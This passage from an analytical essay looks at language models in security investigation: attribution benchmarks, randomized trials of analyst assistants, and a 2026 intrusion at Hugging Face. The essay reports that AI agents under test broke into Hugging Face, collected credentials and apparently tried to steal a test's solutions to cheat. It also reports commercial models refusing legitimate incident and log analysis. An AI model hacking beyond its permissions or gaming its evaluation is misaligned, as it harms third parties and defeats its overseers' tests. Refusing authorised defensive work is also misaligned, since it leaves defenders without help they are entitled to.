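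| Actor linking (Meng and colleagues) | Details of an attack and a list of candidates | Pick the most plausible one | GPT-5 89%, Gemini 2.5 82%, Claude Sonnet 4 65% |

The list of candidates probably explains much of the difference between GPT-5's 39% and 89%, but it can't explain all of it, because the cases also differ from test to test. A list keeps a model from answering with a group's other name and guarantees that the right answer is among the choices. The wholesaler has no such list, and its intruder may be someone no analyst has described. The models in the table date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may score higher.

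### Describing an attacker

Threat-intelligence teams also write profiles of attackers. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on this task with 412 articles from the work of Microsoft's analysts. Each model described the attacker behind an incident and the incident's root cause, and another language model scored the text from 1 to 5. After two rounds of adjustment on about 100 articles, its scores agreed with those of human experts more than 95% of the time.

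GPT-4o scored 1.53 for the accuracy of its attacker profiles and 3.46 for its accounts of the root cause. o3-mini scored 3.66 and 4.63. As expected, both models were better at explaining how an attack happened than at identifying who did it, since articles about incidents usually describe the method in detail.

These scores measure how well a model writes about an attacker more than whether it can identify one. In the example that Chen and colleagues give, a model correctly described WIRTE as a group linked to Hamas but wrote only one line, while the experts wanted the group's history, usual victims and methods. In the results table, a specially trained version of GPT-4o scores within 0.001 of o3-mini on all six measures for attacker profiles. Two different models are unlikely to match that closely by chance, so one of the columns may be a copying error.

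In the same study, Chen and colleagues asked the models to identify the ATT&CK techniques described in an article. GPT-4o found 23% of the techniques that experts had marked, and 28% of those it listed were right. The o3-mini model was right more often (35%) but found fewer (18%). If a model matches an intruder to a group by comparing techniques, the comparison will include mistakes like these. Newer models may well do better.

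### Does the model infer the attacker or remember the answer?

One sample case in AthenaBench lists the malware families VOLDEMORT, DUSTTRAP and TOUGHPROGRESS, the attackers' use of Google Sheets to control their programs, and several of their web addresses. The correct answer is APT41. The reviewers removed the group's name but left in the malware names, so a model trained on the original report, or on any article about it, only has to recall which group was named alongside them.

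In an even clearer example from CyLens, the evidence includes traffic to addresses "known to be associated with APT28" and the correct answer is APT28, so the model can answer without remembering anything.

A model can legitimately recall which group uses a certain program, just as it can recall a published flaw. But someone has to identify the program first, and an intruder who uses tools already on the machine may leave no distinctive one. The wholesaler's intruder, for example, used PowerShell to fetch the first file. A model's success at attributing attacks that involve named malware is therefore a poor guide to how well it attributes attacks that don't.

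Rani and Shukla chose recent reports that the models can't have read in training, so the models can't simply be recalling them, though they can still recognise the malware. In the case that Rani and Shukla describe at length, attackers baited Indian targets with a Pakistani scheme that gives laptops to students. Rani and Shukla's system attributed the attack to APT36, partly because the attackers had used Crimson RAT, a remote-control program that analysts already associated with that group. Its second choice was APT37, which hasn't historically focused on Indian targets.

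The system's mistakes show more about how well it can infer an attacker. It blamed APT29 for an attack by APT28, citing government and defence targets in Europe and techniques such as phishing, which many groups use. It blamed Kimsuky for an attack by Lazarus, mostly because the attackers had imitated a South Korean email provider. Both times it ranked the right group second and got the country right. These cases suggest that models may infer the likely country from an attack's targets and style more reliably than the group, though two cases are weak evidence. Rani and Shukla count these near misses as a sign of robustness, which is fair for an analyst who wants a shortlist but less so for a government deciding which foreign agency to accuse.

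GPT-5's result on AthenaBench is some evidence that the tests measure more than memory. It answered 92% of the benchmark's general knowledge questions correctly but named only 39% of the attackers. Alam and colleagues blame weak reasoning. GPT-5 may also never have read many of the reports, or it may have given names the answer key didn't accept.

A harder problem is that the reports come from people who had already decided who did it. An author who has concluded that APT41 was responsible will naturally describe the evidence that points to APT41 and leave out some of what doesn't. Models see only this selected evidence, whereas the wholesaler's investigators have everything the intruder left and don't know which parts matter. The author's conclusion also serves as the answer key, so if a false flag fooled the author, models are marked correct for being fooled too and wrong for recognizing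 it.

A fairer test would remove the malware names and known addresses and measure how far the scores fell. It would also include attacks by unfamiliar groups and give credit for answering that the evidence isn't enough. Its correct answers would come from cases settled by confessions, court evidence or seized computers, so the test would be small.

### False flags and misplaced confidence

Meng and colleagues tested models on false flags with about 900 yes-or-no questions about whether a clue, such as text copied from another group's tools, was intentionally misleading. F1 scores were 0.679 for GPT-5, 0.501 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.486 for Gemini 2.5. The seven security-specialised models scored between 0.286 and 0.582.

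These results are poor, and possibly worse than they look, because an F1 score depends on how many of the questions have "yes" as the right answer. If half of them do, a program that always answers "yes" has perfect recall and 50% precision, for an F1 score of 0.667. GPT-5 would then have done barely better than that program.

Meng and colleagues then tried a correction. They made versions of each case that changed details such as the date or the victim's industry but kept the attackers' methods and tools the same, and combined the model's answers across the versions. An answer that changed with the date was suspect. The correction raised the false-flag score by 0.088 for GPT-5, to 0.767, and by 0.108 for Claude Sonnet 4, to 0.609. Scores for picking the attacker from a list also rose, by 0.021 for GPT-5.

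The correction treats the victim's industry and location as noise, but analysts reason partly from motive, so changing the victim should change the probabilities. It also keeps the intruder's tools in every altered version, including the planted tool that is the misleading clue in the example with groups A, B and C. Part of the gain may come from combining several answers, which tends to make any unreliable judge more consistent.

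Some of the errors that Meng and colleagues describe are real cases of the mistake in the Bayes example. In 2023, criminals stole data from many organisations through a flaw in MOVEit, a program for transferring files. The theft was attributed early on to a group called Silence because of a downloader called Truebot, but later evidence pointed to the Cl0p gang. The mistake was to assume that only Silence used Truebot. Meng and colleagues also found that security-specialised models relied on memorised pairings, such as a certain tool with a certain group, at a rate of about 18% across all their threat-intelligence tasks, compared with 3% for general models. This is a reason for caution about CyLens's 84%, since training on threat reports is how a model would learn such pairings.

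A model's confidence matters as much as the name it gives, because an investigator may act on an attribution at 86% confidence but not at 57%. In *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025), Mezzi and others found that models doing threat-intelligence work were overconfident and gave different answers to the same question. AURA does not penalize this inconsistency, because it allows three attempts. *From Unreliable to Usable* (2026) takes up the criticism for the narrower task of extracting names and other details from threat reports, and examines which signs of a model's confidence are informative. Extracting a group's name from a text that contains it is much easier than working out who was behind an attack, so solving these problems for extraction would not solve them for attribution.

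The explanation that comes with a verdict doesn't show whether the verdict is right. Rani and Shukla had GPT-4o mark their system's written justifications, which averaged 8.9 out of 10 for fluency and 8.7 for coherence, but those marks measure only the quality of the writing. The justification for blaming Kimsuky was wrong, even though it was specific and plausible, with technique numbers and a reason for ranking Lazarus second.

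## What has happened when models were used in real incidents?

Investigators of real break-ins have no answer key to check a model's findings against, so live cases rarely produce error rates like those in the benchmarks. Most of the evidence is companies' accounts of their own investigations. The fullest account is from Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download. It found an intruder in its systems in July 2026 and used language models for both detection and forensics.

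### The break-in at Hugging Face

A swarm of AI agents uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers run their commands, collected credentials there, and moved into several internal clusters (groups of linked servers) over the weekend of 11 and 12 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery to language models that triage the company's security signals. Several signals taken together revealed the intrusion.

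However, the attack was discovered late, and a benchmark would count it as caught regardless of the delay. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the IT company noze's summary of the later technical report, the agents had administrator rights on several clusters by 22:43 UTC on Saturday. Their last recorded action came at 14:14 on Monday, more than 39 hours later, after the security team had cut their network access. Several detection tools produced signals during the attack, but nothing raised the signals' priority or connected them in time. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend added to the delay.

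The team then used its own agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. The agents rebuilt the timeline, extracted details that could identify the intruder elsewhere, listed the credentials it had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Its technical report of 27 July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, including 7,677 on Saturday 11 July.

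This log was easier to analyze than most. While stopping the attack, the team had recovered records of the intruder's commands from an outside machine that the attacking agents used as their base. Hugging Face's agents had to put the steps of a known attack in order, which is easier than finding an attack among a computer's ordinary activity, as the models in AuditBench had to do. The team could also check many of the steps against its own server logs. Investigators at the wholesaler would have only the company's own records.

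### Finding the hidden secrets

The intruder disguised much of the data it sent out by compressing it, scrambling it with a key and cutting it into pieces, so an ordinary search for passwords and access keys missed most of them. According to noze, the first scan found only 25% of the secrets that were found by decoding the data with the intruder's key. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, deciphered most of the disguised material. If Hugging Face had replaced only the credentials from the first scan, up to three-quarters of the exposed credentials could have kept working.

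The 25% is a share of the secrets found by decoding, so both counts leave out any secrets in the material that GLM-5.2 could not decipher.

Decoding suits a language model because mistakes are easy to notice. With the wrong key, the output is gibberish and the compressed data won't unpack. Separating real damage from decoys has no such check, so if a model had mistaken a real theft for a decoy, the report would have looked just as complete. Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't include how many mistakes the models made or how people checked the results, so the case is good evidence of the models' speed but much weaker evidence of their accuracy.

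### How the operator was identified

When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it had a timeline and a list of identifying details but did not know which model the attacking agents were running on. It wrongly suggested either a commercial model that someone had tricked into ignoring its rules or an unrestricted downloadable one. The agents were running on OpenAI's models, which OpenAI had been testing for hacking ability with some of their safeguards switched off.

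OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes how the two companies made the connection. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems, with no apparent link to Hugging Face at first. The next day, OpenAI's responders searched files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service and found Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response.

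The matching credentials were strong evidence but not quite proof, because the agents had started with credentials that other people had accidentally published, and a second intruder could also have found those. But Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. OpenAI announced the link on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

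The investigators' models helped mainly by preparing evidence. They extracted credentials and other details from the log, the kind of material the companies later compared. It is unclear whether a person or a model at Hugging Face first noticed the server name. OpenAI credits its responders with finding the credentials on its side, and only OpenAI had the records that could confirm the link. Attribution usually relies on resemblance to earlier attacks, but a model choosing from a list of known hacking groups would have been wrong here whichever group it chose.

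Hugging Face also inferred from the agents' actions that they had been trying to cheat on OpenAI's test by stealing the solutions. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which drew on the agents' recorded reasoning, found that about 700 agents had taken part and that they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored. Both explanations involve cheating, so Hugging Face was close, but its log recorded what the agents did and not why.

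Identifying the operator also didn't settle who should be held responsible for the attack. OpenAI calls its models' actions unintended, so nobody sponsored the attack in the usual sense. Schneier (2026) asked in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* why the US wasn't charging OpenAI under its computer-crime law.

### When a model refuses the work

Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after it first tried leading commercial models (Claude Opus and Claude Fable, according to noze) and the providers' safety filters blocked its requests. To analyse an attack, an investigator has to submit the attacker's commands and malicious code, and an attacker who wanted help with them could submit the same text.

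The team therefore ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. Fortune (2026) describes GLM-5.2 as the flagship model of the Beijing company Z.ai, released in mid-June, and cites reporting that it matched Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Hugging Face had the hardware and staff to make this switch during an emergency, but the furniture wholesaler probably would not have them.

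When a model refuses to analyze an incident, the person who needs an answer doesn't get one, but can at least see that the model failed. Filters react to malicious code and attack commands, so they are probably more likely to block the analysis of a real attack than of a false alarm. In an automated system, a refusal delays the investigation if the software passes the blocked alert to a person, but it can cause the system to miss a real attack if the software treats the lack of an answer as a lack of findings.

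Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, tested models on reviewing logs in 2026. Safeguards blocked Claude Fable in 21 of 31 attempts, including all eight at the highest reasoning setting. Even with retries, 10 of the 20 planned reviews never produced a result. If Fable had been right in 90% of the reviews it completed, the team would have received a correct answer to only 45% of its requests. Talos was using an account with relaxed safeguards for recognised security professionals, and it asked the models only to examine logs, not to attack anything.

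The refusals affected some models more than others. Claude Sonnet 5 had none at its low and medium reasoning settings, and one, four and five at the next three settings, up to the maximum. Talos left Fable out of its comparison, so its published ranking covers only models that would do the task.

### The argument over filters

Cisco Talos calls the time that defenders lose to refusals the "safety penalty". When a model refuses, the analyst has to work by hand, while attackers can use downloadable models with few restrictions or remove the safety training from others. Talos argues that the lost time was once worth accepting to use the best commercial models, but that downloadable models are now nearly as good. It wants security teams to decide for themselves what their models may do, and to start by measuring how often the models refuse.

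Cisco Talos discusses several ways for security teams to handle requests that commercial models refuse. A team can run a model on its own hardware, which is expensive and takes specialists, or rent capacity from a provider that adds no filters. It can also keep a commercial model for most work and automatically send refused requests to a smaller model that it controls. This is cheaper, but the weaker model then handles the requests that contain the most dangerous material. The most speculative idea is for companies in one industry to share a model and agree on its rules. Talos adds in its newsletter that teams should be able to lift a particular safeguard temporarily when someone has authorised it.

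The developers argue that the filters stop models from being used for serious attacks. The Hugging Face break-in supports the developers on this point, as well as Talos, because OpenAI (2026) was running its models without the filters it uses in its products. OpenAI also maintains that its production safeguards would have recognised the agents' activity as unsafe. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models, and it recommended that defenders test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

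Much of the disagreement depends on how much worse the downloadable models are. If they are nearly as good, the filters barely affect attackers and mostly hinder defenders. If they are clearly worse, the filters have a real benefit because they keep the best tools away from attackers, though they still hinder defenders who can't get an exemption. Talos does not measure the gap. It also writes that the refusals delayed Hugging Face's response, but Hugging Face's disclosure gives no figure for the delay.

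Both OpenAI and Anthropic offer exemptions, which let them consider who is asking as well as what the request contains. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme after the attack and invited other defenders to apply. Talos had already joined Anthropic's equivalent, the Cyber Verification Program, when Fable blocked two-thirds of its attempts. Members can therefore still be refused, and a company that applies during a break-in may be too late. In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng describes both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refusing security requests from Ng's team, including one to scan its own software. Looking for weaknesses in software is closer to an attacker's work than reading logs is, so there is more reason for a filter to block it.

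### Comparing 66 configurations

Talos compared 66 configurations, each pairing an OpenAI or Anthropic model with a reasoning setting, which controls how much computing the model uses before it answers. Each model received 80,054 artificially generated log records covering six hours of activity at a simulated company, and could examine them with ordinary command-line tools. The instructions left open whether the records were real, and the model had to score them from 0 (certainly real) to 100 (certainly artificial).

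Each configuration reviewed the logs in four roles, such as threat hunter and network analyst, and the average of the four scores made up one panel. Talos ran five panels per configuration and took the median. These are some of the results:

| Configuration | Median score | Lowest and highest panel | Minutes per panel | Cost per panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ultra | 96.25 | 95.00–98.00 | 34 | $55.48 |
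| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.75 | 92.00–95.75 | 25 | $38.55 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 87.25 | 70.25–89.50 | 17 | $28.58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low | 73.00 | 57.25–77.50 | 6 | $5.45 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 58.25 | 46.00–74.00 | 3 | $0.39 |

Increasing reasoning effort did not reliably improve results. It mostly raised GPT-5.6 Sol's scores, but the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna did worse with every increase. Claude Opus 4.8 gained 8 points from the medium to the high setting, then lost 9.5 at the next. Some models also failed to deliver a usable report. At its maximum setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke the required format in 15 of 29 attempts and never completed a panel.

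The median also varied by role, from 31 for detection engineers to 43 for threat hunters, with the other two roles at 35. So more than half of the reviews in every role leaned towards the wrong answer.

The test has a serious weakness as a guide to choosing a model for a SOC. All the data was artificial, so a program that called everything artificial would have scored 100. Without real logs for comparison, we can't tell whether GPT-5.6 Sol was better at recognising fakes or just more likely to call any log artificial. Talos chose the task because it uses the same tools as an investigation and yields a single score, but the models did not have to find an attack. Talos presents the study mainly as a method for teams to repeat on their own cases, which is more defensible than using it to rank models. The test also predates the GPT-6 family.

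### Details that moved from one report to another

Cisco describes an experiment in which a separate team, its incident responders, used language models to write reports on tabletop exercises, where a client's staff talk through an imaginary attack. The team chose these reports because an author can check them at a glance. A forensic report contains many times and file locations that are hard to verify by eye, so an invented detail could easily go unnoticed.

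When the team edited several sample reports in one session, material from one turned up in another, even after someone had deleted the first report's notes from the project's files. A model works from everything in the current conversation, so deleting a source file does not remove what the model has already read. The team solved this by running each prompt in a new session.

These were sample reports, and Cisco doesn't describe a leak between live cases. In real work, the same fault could put a machine name from one client's break-in into another client's report. That would be a false finding and a breach of confidentiality, and the second client might waste hours looking for a machine it doesn't own.

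The models were also inconsistent about what to recommend. Cisco notes that a model given the same facts about a data breach may advise resetting every password in the organisation on one run and only some of them on the next. Cisco's team got better results by splitting the work into small prompts, naming the allowed sources and supplying a fixed template. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best of the models the team tried in late 2025, partly because it pointed out contradictions in the notes.

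Cisco predicted from the experiment that the method would halve drafting time, even counting the time for manual editing and for writing the 10% of the text that the model couldn't produce efficiently. Three reviewers who didn't know that a model had written the sample report praised it, and one found fewer typing and grammar errors than usual. They were assessing the writing, so their praise is weak evidence that the contents were right. The team also tried a prompt for proofreading finished reports. It caught misspellings, but it invented grammar mistakes and missed real ones, with a success rate below 50%, and its results changed when the team reran it on the same draft. Cisco judged it unfit for production use.

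### 176 closed cases

Cisco has also published figures from a SOC at a conference, which triaged 179 incidents and closed 176 of them (98%). This closure rate measures how much work the SOC completed, not how accurately it judged the incidents.

The SOC's miss rate can't be calculated from the published totals unless someone independently checked the 176 closed incidents. Suppose the three remaining incidents were all real attacks. If all 176 closed incidents were harmless, the SOC missed nothing. If two of them were real attacks, it missed two of five, or 40%. The published totals would be the same in both cases.

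Checking only some of the closed incidents would leave the miss rate very uncertain. If an analyst re-examined 60 of them, chosen at random, and found no attacks, the other 116 could still plausibly include as many as seven. Only three real attacks were caught, so the SOC might then have missed seven out of ten. With so few attacks, even one or two misses would change the miss rate greatly, so the SOC would need to check nearly all 176 incidents.

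Mistakes made at a conference are also unlikely to be corrected later, because visitors take their laptops home after a few days, and if one is infected, the visitor's employer will probably be the one to discover it. In the Hugging Face incident, by contrast, the intruder's operator eventually came forward with its own records.

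## Do investigators make fewer errors with a model's help?

Live cases can't show whether a model prevented errors, because nobody investigates the same break-in both with and without one. Several experiments come closer by giving the tool to only some participants. Novices usually did much better with a model's help, while professionals did slightly better or no better. Companies that sell the tools ran or supported most of these experiments, and only one experiment deliberately showed participants wrong verdicts.

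A benchmark of the model alone can't show whether investigators make fewer errors with its help, because people don't always accept a model's verdicts. In a Microsoft trial of phishing emails, an AI agent judged all 93 test emails correctly. Analysts who saw its verdicts still rejected 12% of its correct warnings, so on those emails they did worse with its help than the agent did alone.

Comparing analysts who choose to use a tool with those who don't is also misleading. If the wholesaler's keenest analysts adopt an assistant and make fewer mistakes, they may have been better analysts to begin with. A randomized trial assigns the tool by chance, so the two groups should have similar skills on average, and any large difference in results probably comes from the tool.

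Field studies usually lack such a comparison. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) describe an agent they built and ran in a university's SOC. Analysts reused its output in more than 90% of the cases where they consulted it, and its heaviest users saved an estimated 30 to 50% of their time per case. Use was voluntary, and the team compared the measured times with the analysts' estimates of how long the work took by hand. Such estimates can be far off. In one of Microsoft's trials, novices thought the tool had saved them 38 minutes, but people without it took only 5 minutes longer, partly because many of them gave up.

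### Microsoft's Security Copilot trials

Two trials produced the first randomized evidence on language models in security work. *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) tested Microsoft's assistant on 149 novices in October 2023 and on 147 security professionals between December 2023 and January 2024. Everyone investigated two simulated attacks, one with ransomware and one in which a fraudster used a hijacked mailbox. All used Defender, Microsoft's security console, and a random half also had Copilot.

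Participants answered multiple-choice questions about the attackers' scripts, the facts of the incident and the right response, for up to 5 points per topic. They also wrote a summary of the incident. Microsoft's experts had listed 15 facts that a good summary should contain, and a language model counted how many each summary included.

| Task (maximum score) | Professionals without Copilot | Professionals with Copilot | Novices without Copilot | Novices with Copilot |
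|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script analysis (5) | 3.54 | 3.97 (+12%) | 2.87 | 3.84 (+34%) |
| Incident report (5) | 3.15 | 3.13 (−1%) | 2.88 | 3.59 (+25%) |
| Response steps (5) | 2.95 | 2.97 (+1%) | 2.70 | 3.87 (+43%) |
| Overall (15) | 9.07 | 9.74 (+7%) | 7.15 | 9.67 (+35%) |
| Facts in the summary (15) | 4.67 | 6.95 (+49%) | 5.89 | 10.61 (+80%) |

For professionals, the differences on the incident report and the response steps were small enough to be due to chance. The 7% overall gain was barely statistically significant, since a gap that large would appear in about 4% of trials even if Copilot made no difference. Professionals lost 5.93 points to errors without Copilot and 5.26 with it, a reduction of 11%. Novices lost 32% fewer points with it.

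The three topic scores add up to more than the overall scores, probably because Microsoft removed people who scored worse than guessing, perhaps separately for each topic. Removing people after seeing their results can also make the groups with and without Copilot less comparable. It could have hidden some of Copilot's benefit if people without it scored badly enough to be removed, or some of its harm if it misled people into scoring below chance.

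The large gains on the summaries are the weakest evidence in the trial. Participants could paste in the summary that Copilot wrote, and nobody instructed the marking model to look for false statements, so invented facts did not lower a summary's score. Unaided novices also included more of the facts than unaided professionals, which suggests that the count partly rewarded writing more. Invented facts are a real risk. Banstola and colleagues cite a study by Kramer and others, with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which summaries written by a model alone often left out critical details or contained factual errors.

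Professionals with Copilot were about 23% faster overall, but this figure is partly an estimate because Edelman and colleagues used the relationship between time and score within the unaided group to calculate how long that group would have needed to match the Copilot group's score. On the response questions, Copilot users took 26% longer, which the team attributes to a short task and a tool that often took more than 20 seconds to open. Microsoft's one-page summary, *Speed, Accuracy and Sentiment Gains you can get with Copilot*, lists the three tasks on which professionals got faster but omits the response questions.

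Edelman and colleagues also point out that their tasks closely matched Copilot's features. Copilot could explain a script that the test had already picked out, but the researchers were less sure it was as good at "figuring out what needs figuring out". SentinelLABS raised the same objection to ExCyTIn-Bench.

### Sorting reported phishing emails

Microsoft's next security trial tested an agent that gives its own verdicts on emails that employees have reported as suspicious, most of which are harmless. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, had 167 professional analysts each sort 25 real emails reported by Microsoft employees. One group worked without the agent and got the emails in random order. Another group got the emails with those the agent had flagged at the top, along with its verdicts and reasons. A third group got the emails in the same order as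 the second but saw no sign that an AI was involved.

Because the agent had made no mistakes on these emails, Bono planted some. Each analyst's queue contained one phishing email with a verdict of harmless and one harmless email with a verdict of malicious, each with a plausible reason taken from a similar email. This lowered the agent's precision and recall to 80%, close to what Microsoft measures on large samples. Bono also told the analysts who saw the verdicts roughly how often to expect errors.

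The headline result is that analysts with the agent caught up to 6.5 times as many phishing emails per minute of work. They didn't do this in the trial itself, where everyone went through all 25 emails. Bono calculated the figure for the way the product actually works, in which the agent closes every email it judges harmless and analysts read only the rest. The result depends heavily on the agent's accuracy and on how many of the reported emails are malicious:

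| Agent's precision and recall | Share of emails that are malicious | Phishing emails caught per minute, compared with no agent |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11.8% | 6.5 times |
| 80% | 11.8% | 5.0 times |
| 100% | 20% | 4.0 times |
| 80% | 20% | 3.1 times |

An estimate of 5.0 is better than 6.5 because Microsoft's own measurements support the 80%, and the 11.8% share comes from a random sample of reported emails.

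Most of the gain comes from leaving some emails unopened. Bono applied the same calculation to the group that got the agent's ordering of the emails without its verdicts, and estimated that filtering the queue accounted for 83% of the improvement and the verdicts and explanations for 17%. The speed therefore depends mainly on how well the agent performs by itself.

The 77% improvement in accuracy is a rise in the F1 score from 0.53 to 0.93, and it also assumes an agent that makes no mistakes. If every email that reaches the analysts is a real attack, they can't raise a false alarm, so their precision must be 100%. With an 80% agent, the F1 score was 0.77, a 48% improvement.

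Recall is more worrying. Unaided analysts caught 79% of the phishing emails, and those working behind an 80% agent caught 70%. After adjusting for experience, Bono estimated the difference at 4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and concluded that analysts gained speed without losing protection. The trial is too small to support that conclusion. Bono had set out to check whether recall stayed within about 3 points of the unaided level, and the estimated difference is larger than that.

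Suppose the wholesaler's staff report 1,000 emails, 118 of them malicious. At the average times in the trial, unaided analysts would spend about 39 hours on them and catch 93. With an 80% agent closing the rest, they would read 118 emails in under six hours and catch about 83. (The table of times is labelled in seconds, but its totals only make sense in minutes. The times also imply an even bigger speed-up than Bono reports, so the published figures don't quite fit together.)

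### What the verdicts did to the analysts' errors

Because the participants read all 25 emails, the trial also measured how the agent's verdicts changed their judgment:

| Email | Agent's verdict | Error | Analysts who saw the verdict | Analysts without the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Malicious (correct) | Missed it | 12% | 18% |
| Phishing | Harmless (planted error) | Missed it | 46% | 17% |
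| Harmless | Harmless (correct) | False alarm | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted error) | False alarm | 54% | 48% |

Compared with analysts who didn't see the agent's verdicts, those who did raised less than half as many false alarms on ordinary harmless emails, but missed nearly three times as many of the attacks the agent had wrongly called harmless. The other two differences could be due to chance. If analysts read every email and the agent flags four out of five attacks, these rates give an overall recall of about 81% with the verdicts and 82% without them, so the number of misses stays about the same.

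Analysts who saw the verdicts spent 2.8 minutes on each malicious email, against 1.9 for the unaided group. They spent somewhat less time on harmless emails and finished the whole queue in about 51 minutes on average, against 57 for the unaided group, but both of these differences could be due to chance. They mostly shifted their time to the malicious emails rather than finishing sooner.

Analysts caught 54% of the attacks that the agent had wrongly cleared, although Bono argues that they shouldn't review the emails it clears because they tend to agree with it anyway. For the wholesaler, reading the 882 cleared emails would take about 26 hours and catch about 13 more phishing emails, or roughly two hours for each. A bank might well consider that worthwhile for emails sent to its finance staff.

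### Trials outside Microsoft

The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry association, tested an agent made by Dropzone AI on 148 people with experience in security operations centers or incident response. A random half used the agent to investigate two alerts, one about access to files stored in Amazon's cloud and one about failed logins to Microsoft accounts. The Alliance marked the answers against reference investigations written by experts. The group with the agent was 22% more accurate and 45% faster than the unaided half on the first alert, and 29% more accurate and 61% faster on the second.

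These accuracy gains need checking against the scores in Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025). It gives accuracy on the first alert as 97% with the model and 86% without it, and on the second as 85% and 81%. Those are relative gains of only 13% and 5%, though the two accounts may use different measures. Both alerts seem to have been real attacks, since the study concerned cases in which a person has to confirm a malicious finding, so the trial provides little evidence about false alarms.

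Participants in both groups rated their confidence at about 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4. Virtualization Review presents this as a sign that the agent didn't make people rely on it too much, but it is weak evidence. Relying too much on the agent causes harm when the agent is wrong, and the Alliance gives no figure for how often it was.

The most independent experiment concerns reverse engineering, working out what a program does from the finished file, without its original code. The wholesaler's forensic specialist would do this with the program that the intruder left on the clerk's laptop. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) gave 24 novices and 24 experts two small programs each. Each person analysed one of the two, chosen at random, with a language model's help. The models dated from 2024, with GPT-4o as the default. Two researchers separately marked the participants'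 written explanations and agreed on 98% of the points.

With the model, novices gained understanding, measured in points scored per minute, about twice as fast and matched the experts. Experts showed no significant change. With the model, they needed less than half the time to recognise some standard algorithms, such as a common encryption method, but more than three times as long on two pieces of custom code.

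Points per minute combine speed with correctness, so the number of errors answers the question more directly. Of the 96 explanations, 20 contained at least one false description of the program, 10 written with the model and 10 without. Only people with the model described something that didn't exist. Three of them reported a memory flaw that the model had suggested, and each spent at least 231% more time than average on the relevant part of the program. The model helped people understand more, or faster, but by this count they didn't make errors less often.

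### Novices and experts

Less experienced people gained more than experienced ones in nearly every experiment that compared them. Novices with Copilot scored 9.67 points, slightly above the 9.07 of professionals without it. Another Microsoft trial, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (Bono and Xu, 2024), gives weaker evidence of the same pattern. Copilot raised overall accuracy by 35% among 181 freelancers doing tasks such as explaining failed logins. On the login tasks, the gain was 57% for people with up to three years' experience and 43% for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. A quarter of the group without Copilot admitted using other AI tools, mostly ChatGPT, so the trial probably understates Copilot's benefit over using no AI.

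Edelman and colleagues explain the gap by noting that professionals start from a higher level and have less room to improve. This can't be the whole explanation, because the professionals lost about 40% of the available points without Copilot. On the response questions, novices with Copilot outscored professionals with Copilot, 3.87 to 2.97. The professionals may have ignored Copilot's advice, or they may have had good reasons to prefer responses that didn't match the answer key. The two groups also took part months apart and came from different pools, so only the comparisons within each group are randomized.

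Basque and colleagues found that the model was most useful for well-known algorithms, which experts recognise quickly anyway, and least useful for long or unusual code. This may be another reason why experts gain little, since they still have to work through the difficult code themselves and also check the model's output. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of language models in security work, cites a programming trial in which experienced developers were 19% slower with AI.

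None of this shows that a novice with a model's help can replace an expert. The Copilot trials tested novices on questions that suited the tool, and nobody measured what they did when the tool was wrong.

The earlier study's findings may not hold for better models. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, working alone, on that study's two reverse-engineering programs. GPT-5.5 Pro averaged 6.8 and 6.0 out of 7 points, and Claude Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 did about as well. The ten best humans on each program averaged 6.7 and 5.5, and took four to seven times as long. Some of them probably had a model's help, since about half of the participants on each program did. The programs are also public, so they may have been in the newer models' training data.

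A novice who does twice as well with GPT-4o might therefore do even better by handing the job to a newer model. Doria and colleagues didn't test people and models together, so their results don't show whether an expert would improve GPT-5.5 Pro's answer or make it worse.

### How much weight the trials can bear

| Trial | Who ran or paid for it | How often the tool was wrong | Cases built to mislead people | Misses counted apart from false alarms |
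|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Copilot, 2023–24 (Edelman and colleagues) | Microsoft, which sells it | Not reported | No | No |
| IT administrators, 2024 (Bono and Xu) | Microsoft | Not reported | No | No |
| Phishing agent, 2025 (Bono) | Microsoft | Never on the real emails, and 2 of 25 verdicts after planting | Yes | Yes |
| Dropzone's agent, 2025 (Cloud Security Alliance) | The Alliance, with Dropzone's support | Not reported | No | No |
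| Reverse engineering, 2024–25 (Basque and colleagues) | Mostly public funders, with some money from Google | Not counted overall | No | No, but it counted false descriptions |

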